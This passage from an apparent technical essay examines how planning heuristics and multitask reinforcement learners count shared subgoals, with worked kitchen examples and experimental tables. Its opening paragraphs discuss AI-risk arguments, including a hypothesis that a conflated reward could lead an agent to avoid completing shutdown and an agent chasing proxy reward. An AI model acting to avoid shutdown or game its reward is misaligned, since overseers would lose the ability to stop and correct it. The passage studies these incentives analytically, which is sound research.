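Thorstad objects to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's argument on the grounds that the designers set the weight of each region. If they give the human region a high weight, the agent will move resources into it. The Bit Universe suggests a partial answer, since a high weight only makes the agent maximize its own measure of a good region, and the designers would have to get that measure right too.

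Thorstad (2026) also doubts that designers will misspecify goals badly enough. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands what people want, but only weak evidence about what an agent does after training on a flawed reward. In the three-state example, the agent could know that the owner wants dinner and still earn more proxy reward by boiling water.

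The objection about shuffling doesn't apply to the conflation theorems, because they describe a specific mistake in a common training method, one that always favours useful means, rather than a random error by the designer. But they assume that the agent maximizes its learned reward, and Thorstad notes that artificial agents may not be well described as maximizing anything.

Conflation could make an agent avoid shutdown even when shutdown is its owner's only goal. Marklund and colleagues point out that a conflated reward would then include reward for taking steps towards shutting down. The agent could keep collecting that reward only if it never finished shutting down.

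## Experiments with planners that count shared subgoals once or several times

The conflation theorems describe what an agent would do under stated assumptions. Planners can be tested directly, and researchers have run them on the same problems while varying how they count a shared subgoal. These experiments concern the subgoal's cost rather than its benefit, so the error runs in the opposite direction.

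### Three estimates for one dinner

A planner usually has too many possible plans to examine them all, so it uses a heuristic, a quick estimate of how much work remains to reach the goals from a given state, and first explores the states that seem promising. Counting shared steps exactly is generally too slow, so heuristics simplify the problem. Many assume that a fact stays true once it becomes true, a simplification called delete relaxation. In the kitchen example, this means hot water never cools or runs out.

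Suppose again that boiling costs 3 and that finishing each dish costs 2 once there is hot water. Helmert (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of course slides, defines three heuristics that treat the shared water differently:

- The additive heuristic adds up the costs of everything that a step or a set of goals requires, like the bottom-up rule for AND/OR graphs. It counts the boiling once for each dish, so the estimate is 5 + 5 = 10.
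- The maximum heuristic keeps only the most expensive requirement. Its estimate is 5, which covers one dish and leaves out the work of finishing the other.
- The relaxed-plan heuristic comes from a planner called FF. It picks a source for each requirement, collects the chosen actions into a single plan, and adds up the cost of that plan. Boiling, brewing and cooking cost 7, which is correct.

The next table adds a kitchen with five dishes that all need the same water, and an example of Helmert's with five goals and six actions.

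| | Two dishes | Five dishes | Helmert's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum heuristic | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cheapest plan | 7 | 13 | 6 |
| Relaxed-plan heuristic | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| Additive heuristic | 10 | 25 | 21 |

In the last column, every goal depends on one action that costs 3, and the additive heuristic counts this action several times. The relaxed-plan heuristic counts it once, but its estimate is still 1 too high. Another action achieves two goals together, but a different action achieves one of them at lower cost when that goal is considered alone. The heuristic picks an action for each goal separately, so it includes both actions.

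A heuristic is admissible if its estimate never exceeds the true cost. The search method A\* expands the state with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. With an admissible heuristic, it always returns a lowest-cost plan. Of the three heuristics, only the maximum heuristic is admissible. Helmert notes that the additive heuristic often vastly overestimates costs because it ignores synergies between subgoals. But it is usually much more informative than the maximum heuristic, and it works reasonably well in greedy search, which follows the lowest estimate and ignores the cost so far.

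### Which way the error points

Because the additive heuristic counts one boiling twice, it overestimates the cost of plans that rely on boiling. In the kitchen where a microwave can heat water for the tea and a pan can heat water for the pasta, each at a cost of 2, the heuristic leaves out the kettle and gives 8, although the kettle plan costs 7. Here, the subgoal gets too little weight because it is shared. The relaxed-plan heuristic also gives 8, because it selects each dish's source of hot water separately.

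The error shrinks once the planner tries the shared step. After boiling the kettle, the robot has spent 3 and has 4 to go, for a total of 7. After using the microwave, it has spent 2 and has an estimated 6 to go, for a total of 8. A search that compares these totals will continue from the kettle, which has the lower one.

At this point over-counting can even favour the shared step. In the original kitchen, boiling the water reduces the additive estimate from 10 to 4, while the true remaining cost falls only from 7 to 4. A greedy search may therefore boil the water before doing some unrelated chore, though this order usually does no harm. The extra attraction depends on the parent goals, because the planner calculates the estimate from its current goals. If the owner cancels both dishes and the planner starts again, boiling the water no longer reduces the estimate.

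### Crediting steps already in the plan

A partial-order planner works on an unfinished plan instead of moving from state to state. It keeps a list of open conditions, which are requirements it has not yet linked to a step. *The Additive Heuristic for POCL Planning* (Younes and Simmons, 2003) estimated the work remaining in such a plan by summing the additive cost of every open condition.

This makes over-counting last longer. Suppose the plan already contains a boiling step for the tea, and the pasta's need for hot water is still open. The estimate adds another 3 for that need until the planner links it to the existing step. In *Accounting for Positive Interaction*, Younes and Simmons changed the heuristic so that an open condition adds nothing if a step in the plan could meet it and does not have to come after the step that needs it. The pasta's hot water then adds 0 to the estimate.

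They tested both versions of the heuristic in their planner VHPOP on problems from three domains: DriverLog (drivers and trucks), ZenoTravel (air passengers) and Satellite (satellites that take images). The published comparison covers five problems from each domain. VHPOP tried each problem with four rules for choosing what to work on next, making 20 runs for each heuristic in each domain. Unsuccessful runs exhausted the 512 megabytes of memory.

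| Domain | Runs finished with the additive heuristic | Runs finished with credit for reuse |
|---|---|---|
| DriverLog | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| ZenoTravel | 4 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Satellite | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Crediting reuse often made planning much faster as well. On one DriverLog problem, it cut planning time from 87.58 seconds to 2.01. In Satellite, the revised version was faster in 13 of the 14 runs that both versions finished, but it failed in six runs that the over-counting version completed. On one problem, the over-counting version took about two seconds under each of the four rules, while the revised version ran out of memory every time.

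Younes and Simmons warn that the revised heuristic can give too much credit, since the planner may later need a new step after all. This could explain the failures in Satellite, though the experiment did not test this. The heuristic also misses some shared steps. If neither dish has a boiling step yet, it counts two boilings, whereas FF's relaxed plan would count one.

### Sets of actions instead of sums

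Another remedy is to track which actions each estimate includes. Keyder and Geffner (2007), in *Heuristics for planning with action costs*, introduced the set-additive heuristic, which passes sets of actions from requirements to goals instead of numbers. Tea has the set {boil, brew} and pasta has {boil, cook}. Their union is {boil, brew, cook}, which costs 7. The ordinary additive heuristic is equivalent to keeping duplicates, so it counts "boil" twice.

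Keyder and Geffner compared the heuristics in six domains where actions differ in cost. The clearest comparison uses weighted A\*, a version of A\* that multiplies the heuristic's estimate by a constant, here 5. Each domain had 20 problems except Depots, which had 22, and each run had a 30-minute limit.

| Problems solved | Additive | Set-additive | FF's relaxed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 0 | 0 | 0 |
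| Rovers | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Zenotravel | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Depots | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Driverlog | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Costgrid | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total of 122 | 62 | 57 | 49 |

The additive heuristic, which can count a shared subgoal more than once, solved the most problems. Keyder and Geffner attribute its lead over the set-additive heuristic to speed, since adding two numbers takes less time than merging two sets. In Costgrid, where the agent crosses a grid, no step or goal has more than one requirement, so nothing is counted twice and the two heuristics give the same estimates.

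Sets have the different advantage of identifying specific actions. FF's own search method, enforced hill climbing, looks for a nearby state with a lower estimate and tries only actions that seem useful based on the relaxed plan. A bare sum doesn't identify any actions, so Keyder and Geffner could not use the additive heuristic this way. With hill climbing, the set-additive heuristic solved 116 of the 122 problems and FF's heuristic solved 117.

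The set-additive version often found lower-cost plans than FF, especially in Satellite, Zenotravel and Costgrid. This is weak evidence for counting shared steps once, because FF does that too. The main difference is that FF's heuristic counts actions and ignores their costs. When all actions cost the same, the two heuristics gave similar estimates and led to plans of roughly equal cost.

Keyder and Geffner (2008) followed with a simpler method in *Heuristics for Planning with Action Costs Revisited*. It first calculates the ordinary additive costs and records the lowest-cost action that achieves each requirement. It then works backwards from the goals, collecting the recorded actions and counting each one once. The over-counted costs therefore determine which actions go into the relaxed plan, but not the plan's total cost. These relaxed plans were normally as good as those made by passing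 whole sets, so passing sets was usually not worth the extra time.

Tests on 11 domains compared the new planner with FF and with planners that take costs into account, such as SGPlan, LPG and Sapa. The new planner found the best plans in almost all the domains, but it was somewhat slower than FF on most problems.

The main exception was Simplified Rovers, in which a robot collects rock samples from a grid. Facts stay true under delete relaxation, so the robot in effect remains at every place it has visited and can set out from any of them. If two rocks lie in opposite directions from the start, the relaxed plan leaves out the drive back that the real robot has to make, because being at the start is a shared subgoal that stays achieved. Counting each action only once therefore underestimates the driving needed.

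Keyder and Geffner used a heuristic that estimates the length of a route through all the places the robot must visit. When the rocks were optional goals, the resulting plans cost much less than those of any other planner tested. When every rock was required, only LPG did about as well.

### Dividing an action's cost between estimates

A planner that must guarantee a lowest-cost plan can't use an estimate that may be too high. The maximum heuristic never overestimates, but it ignores most of the work. In *New Admissible Heuristics for Domain-Independent Planning*, Haslum, Bonet and Geffner (2005) add estimates safely by assigning each action's whole cost to one estimate and treating the action as free in all the others. If boiling is assigned to the tea's estimate, tea costs 5 and pasta costs 2, for the correct total of 7. The sum can never exceed the cost of a real plan, because the estimates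 together count the cost of each action in the plan at most once.

In one of their examples, a robot must stack a row of *n* blocks on a table into a tower, which takes *n* − 1 moves. The maximum heuristic estimates 1 move, because any single block can reach its place in one move. A stronger version, which considers the pair of subgoals that takes the most moves, estimates 2. Counting each block's moves in a separate estimate and adding the estimates gives exactly *n* − 1.

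To assign actions to goals automatically, the program starts with one estimate for each goal. It tests how far each estimate would fall if a group of related actions were not counted, and assigns those actions to the goal whose estimate would fall the most. Adding the resulting estimates together let A\* examine fewer states than the pair heuristic alone in six domains, including Blocksworld and Satellite, but made no difference in Pipesworld. The calculation took more time in every domain from the planning competition, but the planner still solved more problems in two of them, where it quickly ran out of memory with the pair heuristic alone.

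Assigning the whole cost of a shared subgoal to one goal's estimate can make the total too low. In the kitchen with a microwave and a pan, suppose the kettle's cost of 3 is assigned entirely to the tea. The tea's estimate is then based on the microwave instead and comes to 4. The pasta's estimate counts the kettle's cost as 0 and comes to 2, so the total is 6. If the kettle's cost is split evenly, with 1.5 assigned to each, both estimates include the kettle and come to 3.5, for a total of 7, the true minimum.

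Katz and Domshlak (2008), in *Optimal Additive Composition of Abstraction-based Admissible Heuristics*, worked out how to find the best division. This general method is called cost partitioning. For a state $s$, the planner solves

$$\max \sum_i h_i(s, c_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i(a) \le c(a) \ \text{ for every action } a$$

Here $c(a)$ is the real cost of action $a$, $c_i(a)$ is the part of that cost assigned to estimate $i$, and $h_i$ is estimate $i$ computed with its assigned costs. Katz and Domshlak proved that linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, solves this optimization in polynomial time for many estimates based on simplified versions of the planning problem. The result is never lower than the largest of the separate estimates.

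These shares are useful only for keeping the total safe. Like the Shapley shares of the boiling cost, they would be a poor guide to which dish the robot should cancel.

The best division can be different in every state, so the planner may have to solve a large linear program thousands of times. In recent experiments, the better estimates have usually not justified this computation, although Katz and Domshlak expected that they eventually would. *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning* (Barral, Cappart and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of dividing costs on 348 problems from six domains, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

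| Division of each action's cost | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Whole cost to one estimate | 198 |
| Saturated cost partitioning | 285 |
| Best division for each state | 157 |
| Division predicted by a neural network | 133 to 137 |

Saturated cost partitioning processes the estimates in order and gives each one only as much cost as it needs to keep its current value. In the kitchen with a microwave, the tea's estimate comes first and is 4. It would still be 4 if the kettle cost only 2, so the method assigns 2 of the kettle's cost of 3 to the tea and leaves 1 for the pasta. The pasta's estimate is then 1 + 2 = 3, and the total is 7. The method finds the correct figure here without solving a linear program.

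Its advantage in the experiment came mostly from one domain, Miconic, where an elevator carries passengers between floors. It solved 146 of the 150 Miconic problems, while the best division solved 50. In logistics, the best division solved 33 problems and it solved 26.

Predicting how to divide each action's cost took the neural network only 3.42 percent of the evaluation time, but preparing its input and computing the estimates were slow. The network's final layer makes the shares of each action's cost add up to 1, so even a bad prediction can't make the total estimate too high.

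Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, describe saturated cost partitioning as one of the strongest methods for combining estimates of this kind. They had a language model write programs that choose which facts each estimate covers, then combined the estimates with this method. Their planner solved 61 of 210 problems, while the two best standard methods solved 75 and 74. The whole gap came from the Miconic domain, without which their planner solved 57 problems and the other two solved 55 each. When all facts except the goals were chosen at random instead, the planner solved 41. A poor choice of facts weakens the estimates, but their sum remains admissible because the costs are divided among them.

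### Agents that hold several goals at once

These planners receive all their goals at the start. A BDI agent takes on goals over time and carries out ready-made plans for several of them in parallel, so it can repeat a step because two plans contain it. In 2003, Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff proposed a way for such an agent to detect plans that serve more than one goal. Their method uses goal-plan trees with a summary at each node, which separates the effects a goal or plan will definitely have from those it may have, depending on how the agent carries it out. *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem* (Shaw, Farwer and Bordini, 2008) compares this approach to earlier work on coordinating several agents.

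In later tests on JACK, a commercial agent platform, this kind of reasoning added little computing time. The benefit was statistically significant even when the goals interacted only slightly. The tests also covered reasoning about conflicts between goals, so the benefit did not come from shared steps alone.

The 2003 method merges only whole plans, and only when one plan's effects completely cover the other's. Xu, McAreavey and colleagues (2019), in *Intention Interleaving Via Classical Replanning*, give an example where this is too strict. A Mars rover has to send soil results and images to Earth. Each plan opens a connection, sends its data and closes the connection. Neither plan's effects cover the other's, so the rover would carry out six actions. Merging individual steps reduces this to four, because the rover can send both sets of data over one connection.

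Xu and colleagues translate the agent's goal-plan trees into an ordinary planning problem. An existing planner then looks for an order of steps that completes every goal with as few actions as possible. Two steps can merge if they are identical, belong to different goals and are consecutive, and if every step in the merged plan can still run. As with merging tasks by name, the designer has to make sure that steps that need to happen twice, such as adding a spoonful of sugar, are not merged. In a simulated manufacturing scenario, this method significantly reduced the number of actions while still achieving all the goals.

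Sharing can also help an agent recover from failure. Suppose the robot is about to brew tea and finds that the water has gone cold. Many BDI platforms would drop the current plan and try another way to make tea. The scheduler in *Robust Execution of BDI Agent Programs by Exploiting Synergies Between Intentions* (Yao, Logan and Thangarajah, 2016) first checks whether the agent's other plans will restore the missing condition. If the robot is going to boil water for the pasta anyway, it can do that first and then return to the tea.

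Yao and colleagues tested the scheduler on randomly generated sets of ten goal-plan trees, with 50 trials for each setting. Between 0 and 30 percent of the actions could fail, and those actions failed 10 to 50 percent of the time. They compared the scheduler with an agent that worked on its goals in turn and tried another plan after each failure, measuring how many goals each agent achieved and how often it had to abandon a plan. They report that their scheduler outperformed the standard approach with modest extra computing.

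*Multiagent Intention Progression with Reward Machines* (2022) lists this kind of scheduling as one of three main approaches for single agents, alongside summaries and a coverage-based method. It notes that researchers have done much less work on groups of agents, where one agent's step can also help or hinder another's goals.

Yao and colleagues' scheduler chooses each step by simulating many random continuations and scoring each one by the number of top-level goals achieved at the end. Boiling water therefore adds to the score only through the dishes it makes possible, and each dish counts once. If the owner cancels both dishes and the agent removes their trees, boiling water no longer adds to the score.

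## Experiments with learning agents that share skills between tasks

A planner calculates its estimates from a model, so the formula determines how often it counts a shared subgoal. A learning agent gets its values from experience, and sharing can affect those values in other ways. A routine with many callers gets more practice, its callers may need different things from it, and one caller may affect its training much more than another.

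### Taxi experiments

Dietterich tested MAXQ on the version of the taxi task in which the passenger chooses a new destination on 30 percent of trips and each move slips sideways 20 percent of the time. The comparison included flat learning and two forms of MAXQ. In one form, every routine's tables distinguish all the states of the world. In the other, which uses state abstraction, each routine's tables leave out whatever the routine doesn't need. The tables for Navigate, for example, leave out the passenger's location.

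On average over 100 runs, MAXQ started better than flat learning, with or without state abstraction, because the hierarchy rules out useless actions such as trying to put down a passenger who isn't in the taxi. MAXQ with state abstraction reached the best policy the hierarchy allows after about 40,000 steps, and flat learning needed roughly twice as many to reach the same level. But MAXQ took longer than flat learning to reach a good policy when it had no state abstraction.

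The pickup and delivery tasks shared the Navigate routine in MAXQ both with and without abstraction, so sharing a routine is not enough to speed up learning. Without abstraction, the taxi keeps separate entries for driving to a waiting passenger and driving with a passenger aboard. What it learns on the way to a pickup therefore doesn't help it with the delivery.

Dietterich found the same pattern in a maze of 100 squares that Leslie Kaelbling had introduced. The agent travels between random squares through 12 landmarks, and the routine for reaching a landmark serves many destinations. Flat learning has to store 40,000 values, while MAXQ with state abstraction stores 6,171. MAXQ learned roughly three times as fast as flat learning when it used state abstraction, but much more slowly than flat learning when it didn't.

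The shared routines made the final policy worse. Flat learning eventually did better in the taxi task, because a taxi committed to Navigate responds slowly when the passenger changes destination. Dietterich then gradually reduced the number of steps the taxi had to take before it could choose again, from 500 to 1. Performance dropped at first because the taxi entered states where its value estimates were still poor, but soon recovered and became optimal. In the maze, the hierarchical agent needed about one more move per trip than the flat learner, even with these interruptions.

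State abstraction can also leave a routine with rewards it can't predict. Suppose running out of fuel carries a penalty of 20 and Navigate ignores fuel. The same move from the same square then brings the penalty only sometimes, and Navigate's tables can't account for the difference. Dietterich therefore assigns the fuel penalty to Root.

Marthi and colleagues tested the effect of ignoring rewards that come after a routine ends. Their taxi works in a 6-by-6 grid with two waiting passengers, who differ in location, destination and generosity, giving 15,552 states. After each delivery the taxi stays where it is, and either the run ends or new passengers appear. One learner ignored all rewards after the current routine. Another directly learned exit values, the rewards expected after the routine ends, and a third calculated them from the parent routine's values.

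Over 10 runs, calculating exit values worked slightly better than learning them directly. The learner without exit values settled on a slightly worse policy because it too readily served generous passengers going to remote places. Suppose a trip to a corner earns 12 after costs and a trip to the centre earns 10, but the taxi needs four more moves to reach its next passenger from the corner. The corner trip is then worth only 8 in comparison, but this learner still chooses it.

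The trained agent gives the routine too much weight because the learner leaves out a later penalty, not because it counts a reward once for each parent task. It would make the same mistake if only one task called the routine.

### Rewards passed down a subtask graph

Navigate is a shared procedure. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Zero-shot Generalization with Subtask Dependencies*, Sohn, Oh and Lee (2018) studied tasks that also contain shared achievements. An agent in their Mining domain, which resembles the video game *Minecraft*, can make a stone pickaxe once and use it for every later job that requires one.

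A subtask graph lists each subtask, its precondition, and the reward for completing it. Preconditions combine subtasks with AND and OR. Lighting a furnace, for example, requires firewood or coal. Some also contain NOT, so completing one subtask can block another. The agent already has a skill for each subtask and must choose an order that earns as much reward as possible in limited time.

Sohn and colleagues' *graph reward propagation* policy scores each subtask by how much completing it would help. An exact AND or OR jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no useful slope. The policy replaces both with smooth curves and calculates

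$$\tilde U = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i r_i\,(x_i + \tilde e_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for subtask $i$, $x_i$ is 1 if the agent has completed it and 0 otherwise, and $\tilde e_i$ measures how nearly its precondition holds. Half of each reward is for meeting the precondition and half is for completing the subtask. The score of subtask $k$ is the slope of this total:

$$\frac{\partial \tilde U}{\partial x_k} = \frac{1}{2}r_k + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i r_i\,\frac{\partial \tilde e_i}{\partial x_k}$$

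The agent is more likely to choose subtasks with higher scores.

The kitchen shows how this works for a precondition with two parents. Let boiling water have a reward of −3, tea 10 and pasta 6, and suppose for now that each dish requires only hot water. With the constants that Sohn and colleagues used for Mining, the calculation before the water boils is as follows:

1. The slope of each dish's smoothed precondition with respect to hot water is about 0.291.
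2. Tea adds ½ × 10 × 0.291 = 1.46 to the score for boiling.
3. Pasta adds ½ × 6 × 0.291 = 0.87.
4. Boiling's own reward adds ½ × (−3) = −1.5.
5. The total score is 0.83.

Hot water's score is therefore a path sum, with the slopes as link weights. Adding the paths is correct here because the owner values the two dishes independently. The score is much smaller than the water's marginal value, but it is only used to rank the subtasks.

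These slopes change as the agent makes progress, whereas the weights in a simple path sum are fixed. If the tea also requires leaves, the tea's slope for hot water is 0.10 while the leaves are missing and rises to 0.29 once the robot has fetched them.

The smooth OR can give a subgoal too much weight. Suppose the robot can cook the pasta with water from either the kettle or a tap, and the tap water is already in the pan. The kettle no longer helps with the pasta, but the slope is still about 0.15, so the pasta adds 0.46 to the score for boiling. The published formula keeps this term even after the robot has served the pasta, although a program could remove finished subtasks in a separate step.

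In this version of the formula, reward travels down only one level. If the only reward is for a dinner that requires both tea and pasta, boiled water gets no credit, although both dishes need it. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Autonomous Inference of Subtask Dependencies* (2020), a follow-up, changes the formula so that reward travels down several levels. By the chain rule, the dinner's reward then reaches boiled water once through the tea and once through the pasta, and the two amounts are added, as in the diamond. How much this inflates the score depends on the smoothing, because each path's slope is smaller while the other dish is missing.

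### Results with subtask graphs

Sohn and colleagues also trained a neural network to imitate the formula, then improved it with ordinary reinforcement learning. They compared the formula and the network with a greedy policy, which always takes the largest immediate reward, and with a random policy. In the Playground domain, a score of 0 is the random policy's average reward and 1 is the optimal policy's. The Mining scores are average rewards. The agents had not seen any of the test graphs.

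| | Playground, graphs of 13 subtasks | Playground, deepest graphs | Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.820 | 0.527 | 8.19 |
| Reward propagation formula | 0.721 | 0.424 | 6.16 |
| Greedy policy | 0.164 | 0.228 | 3.39 |
| Random policy | 0 | 0 | 2.79 |

The greedy policy did badly partly because some Playground subtasks give a small immediate reward but make more valuable subtasks impossible. The formula avoids many of these subtasks. Sohn and colleagues think the network did even better because it learned to estimate how long each subtask would take, which the formula doesn't include. When they used the network to guide a tree search, performance rose to about 0.97 with 33,000 simulated steps. Finding the optimal policy by exhaustive search took about 648 million steps.

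Although one subtask in a Mining example had a negative reward, the trained agent completed it and its preconditions as early as possible because many other subtasks required it. The agent then mined minerals that require a stone pickaxe. This is how an agent should treat a widely shared subgoal. The example doesn't show whether the agent would have given up too much for it, because the agent never had to choose between that subtask and something worth more.

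In the 2020 follow-up, the agent has to work out the graph itself. It tries subtasks, records which ones become available, and fits a decision tree to find each precondition. After 20 practice games of the strategy game *StarCraft II*, it inferred the game's 163 preconditions with more than 94 percent precision and 96 percent recall. It learned not to construct buildings it didn't need for training units, such as the sensor tower.

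The follow-up also used a simulated kitchen with 148 subtasks, such as picking up an egg or putting a pan on the stove. The agent received a reward only for serving food or drink, so the subtasks leading up to that were valuable only because they helped it serve something. After 20 practice episodes, it served about two items in an episode of 20 subtasks, while a standard hierarchical learner and a random policy earned almost nothing.

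### Several tasks training one skill

Agents in the subtask-graph experiments start with their skills already trained. In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016), the agent instead learns its skills by training on several tasks at once. The designer gives each task a "sketch", a list of named steps such as "get wood, use toolshed" for making planks. The agent isn't told what the names mean, and it usually gets no reward until it finishes the whole task. Each name has its own small neural network, which is used and trained in every task whose sketch includes that name.

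In the crafting game, "get wood" appears in eight of the ten sketches and "use axe" in only one. The training update for a skill is the sum of the updates from all the tasks that use it:

$$\nabla_{\theta_b} J = \sum_{\tau\,:\,b \in K_\tau} \nabla_{\theta_b} J_\tau$$

Here $\theta_b$ are the adjustable numbers in the network for skill $b$, $K_\tau$ is the sketch for task $\tau$, and $J_\tau$ is the expected reward from that task. The formula adds directions for improving the skill, though it resembles a path sum, which adds amounts of value. "Get wood" gets more training because more tasks use it, but the extra training doesn't make the agent value wood more, and the sketch still determines when the agent gets wood.

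Andreas and colleagues point out that a shared skill has no single value function, because the reward that follows it depends on the task. They therefore train a separate "critic" for each task to estimate future reward. When they replaced these critics with a constant, the agent performed less than half as well as the full version after 3 million episodes.

The complete method finished 89 percent of the crafting tasks. A single policy for all tasks finished 49 percent, separate policies 44 percent, and the option-critic method, which has to discover its own skills, 47 percent. When Andreas and colleagues held out two four-step tasks, the agent combined its existing skills as the sketches specified and completed the tasks 77 percent of the time without further training.

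Summing updates can still delay learning and sometimes bias it, according to *DiGrad* (2018), which considers agents in which some actions affect several tasks and others affect only one. For example, turning a robot's waist might move both hands, while bending an elbow moves only one. The update for the shared action is the sum over the tasks it affects, so it tends to be larger than the others. *DiGrad* proposes dividing the shared update by the number of tasks.

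Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that sharing inflates weight, but here sharing increases the size of a training step. Dividing the step by the number of tasks makes its size comparable with that of the other steps without changing its direction. The value of a subgoal that several independent goals need is a total, not an average, so dividing it by the number of goals would be wrong.

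### Tasks that dominate or interfere

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) explains that a task affects learning more when its total rewards are larger, so reward size, as well as the number of tasks, helps determine which tasks shape a shared skill. Clipping every reward to the same maximum only partly corrects this imbalance, because a task with frequent rewards still produces a larger total than an equally important task with rare ones. The imbalance also changes during training, since the agent earns more as it improves.

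In *Mix&Match* (2018), an agent trained jointly on several tasks concentrated on a navigation task in which it could collect many apples, and it did comparatively poorly on harder tasks. *Mix&Match* addressed this by having a specialist policy for each task share control with the common policy during training, and by selecting for the common policy's performance alone. The resulting agent learned to play two difficult laser-tag games well and lost only a little performance in the navigation task.

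Andreas and colleagues deal with dominance by choosing which tasks the agent practises. The agent starts with tasks that have short sketches and moves on to longer ones once it does well. Among the available tasks, it practises those with low average rewards more often. Both parts of this schedule improved learning.

A different problem arises when tasks are the same up to a shared subgoal and then require different behaviour. *QMP* (2023) tested this with a simulated arm that has to reach a series of subgoals. A method that shared all behaviour between tasks learned quickly at the beginning of two tasks that start the same way, but did worse after their second subgoal, where their objectives diverge. It did especially badly on two other tasks that require conflicting behaviour after the first subgoal.

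*QMP* instead lets each task use another task's behaviour selectively. This worked about as well as not sharing, or better, on every task. It helped most on a task that rarely rewards the agent, which the agent couldn't solve without sharing. Interference therefore depends on what the tasks need after the shared subgoal, and a method that accounts for this can keep most of the benefit of sharing.

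*Multitask Soft Option Learning* (2019) proposes a compromise between one shared routine and separate ones. Each option has a shared version, which describes its usual behaviour, and a separate version for each task. Training keeps each task's version close to the shared one, which protects against unlearning a useful skill, but lets it move away if the usual behaviour doesn't earn enough reward. This would help with the routine whose callers need different exits, because the less frequent caller could learn its own exit without starting from scratch.

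### Planning over a set of subgoals

Policy sketches avoid giving a skill one value, but other methods do calculate a value for each subgoal. Lo, Roice and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, treat a small set of subgoals as the places on a simplified map. For each pair of nearby subgoals, the agent learns the reward it can expect on the way and a discount for how long the trip takes. It then calculates

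$$\tilde v(g) = \max_{g'}\left[\,\tilde r(g,g') + \tilde\Gamma(g,g')\,\tilde v(g')\,\right]$$

Here $\tilde v(g)$ is the value of subgoal $g$, $\tilde r$ is the expected reward on the way to the next subgoal $g'$, and $\tilde\Gamma$ is the discount. The formula takes the maximum over next subgoals, not the sum. If the best route from a doorway is worth 0.9 and another is worth 0.8, the doorway is worth 0.9, however many other routes there are.

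This is right for alternatives, but it can undervalue an achievement that serves several goals at once. In the original kitchen, hot water can lead to tea, worth 8 after fetching the leaves, or to pasta, worth 4. If the map contains only "tea served" and "pasta served", and the task ends at either one, hot water gets a value of 8 instead of 12. The map also needs a subgoal such as "tea served and water still hot", from which the robot can go on to make the pasta.

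Lo and colleagues use these approximate values as the potential in potential-based reward shaping, not as replacements for the agent's own values, so the best policy stays the same even if a subgoal has the wrong value. One of their tests has four connected rooms, with a reward only at the goal and subgoals at the four doorways and the goal itself. After one episode of random exploration, a simple learner had updated only the value of the last step before the goal. With the subgoal values, it updated the value of every action it had tried.

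Agents with subgoal values learned the best route much faster. The method also sped up learning in a game where the agent steers a ball around obstacles, although Lo and colleagues chose the subgoals somewhat randomly. Very poor subgoals could make learning worse. In these tests, the agent received its subgoals in advance and had already learned the map, so the results show the benefit of having good subgoal values but not the effort needed to find them.

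### Actions that serve several goals at once

A robot can also save effort by choosing actions that make progress towards several subgoals, even when no subgoal is shared. *Coarticulation in Markov Decision Processes* (Rohanimanesh, Platt and colleagues, 2004) names this after the way people shape one speech sound while preparing for the next.

Their agent ranks its subgoals by priority and already has a policy for each. At every step it works as follows:

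1. It lists the actions that are good enough for the top subgoal. An action qualifies if it leads to a better state on average and the expected cost of reaching the subgoal stays within a set limit.
2. It keeps those that are also good enough for the second subgoal. If there are none, it ignores the second subgoal for this step and keeps the whole list.
3. It does the same for each remaining subgoal in order, then takes one of the actions that are left.

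A number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 limits how much an agent can raise the expected cost of reaching its top subgoal to make a small detour past a less important one. With $\varepsilon = 0.9$, an agent whose best route has an expected cost of 9 can take an action that raises it to 10, because 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10.

Rohanimanesh and colleagues tested this in a 10-by-10 grid where the agent had to visit several marked squares and its moves failed 10 percent of the time. With four squares, it finished in fewer steps on average than an agent that visited them one at a time, whatever the starting position. The method worked best with $\varepsilon$ at about 0.85. Higher values left too few actions to choose from, and lower values allowed routes that were too indirect. The method also did better in every test with 2 to 50 squares, since more squares mean more chances to visit one on the way to another.

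This design gives an action no extra weight for the number of subgoals it serves. The agent won't choose an action that sets back its top subgoal by more than the allowed limit, even if the action would serve forty-nine minor ones. This prevents one kind of excess weight, but the agent may also reject a detour just over the limit that would serve all forty-nine. Rohanimanesh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent should sometimes accept a worse result on an important subgoal to do better overall.

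### Measuring value against number of parents

None of these experiments measured how a subgoal's learned value changes with the number of goals it serves. The agents' scores show whether sharing skills improved their performance, but an agent can perform well while overvaluing a subgoal if its tasks never make it choose between that subgoal and something more valuable.

The subtask-graph environments would suit such an experiment, because a program can generate graphs with any structure and rewards. Each graph would contain a subgoal S with one, two or four parents. The table gives the correct value of S and its path sum in four arrangements, calculated as for the diamond, with effort ignored.

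| How the parents provide reward | Correct value with 1, 2 and 4 parents | Path sum with 1, 2 and 4 parents |
|---|---|---|
| They divide a total of 24 equally | 24, 24, 24 | 24, 24, 24 |
| Each is worth 24 independently | 24, 48, 96 | 24, 48, 96 |
| A goal worth 24 needs all of them | 24, 24, 24 | 24, 48, 96 |
| Any one is enough for a goal worth 24 | 24, 24, 24 | 24, 0, 0 |

The third arrangement is the most informative. If an agent there gives S more weight as the number of parents rises, it is counting the same reward more than once. The same increase would be correct in the second arrangement.

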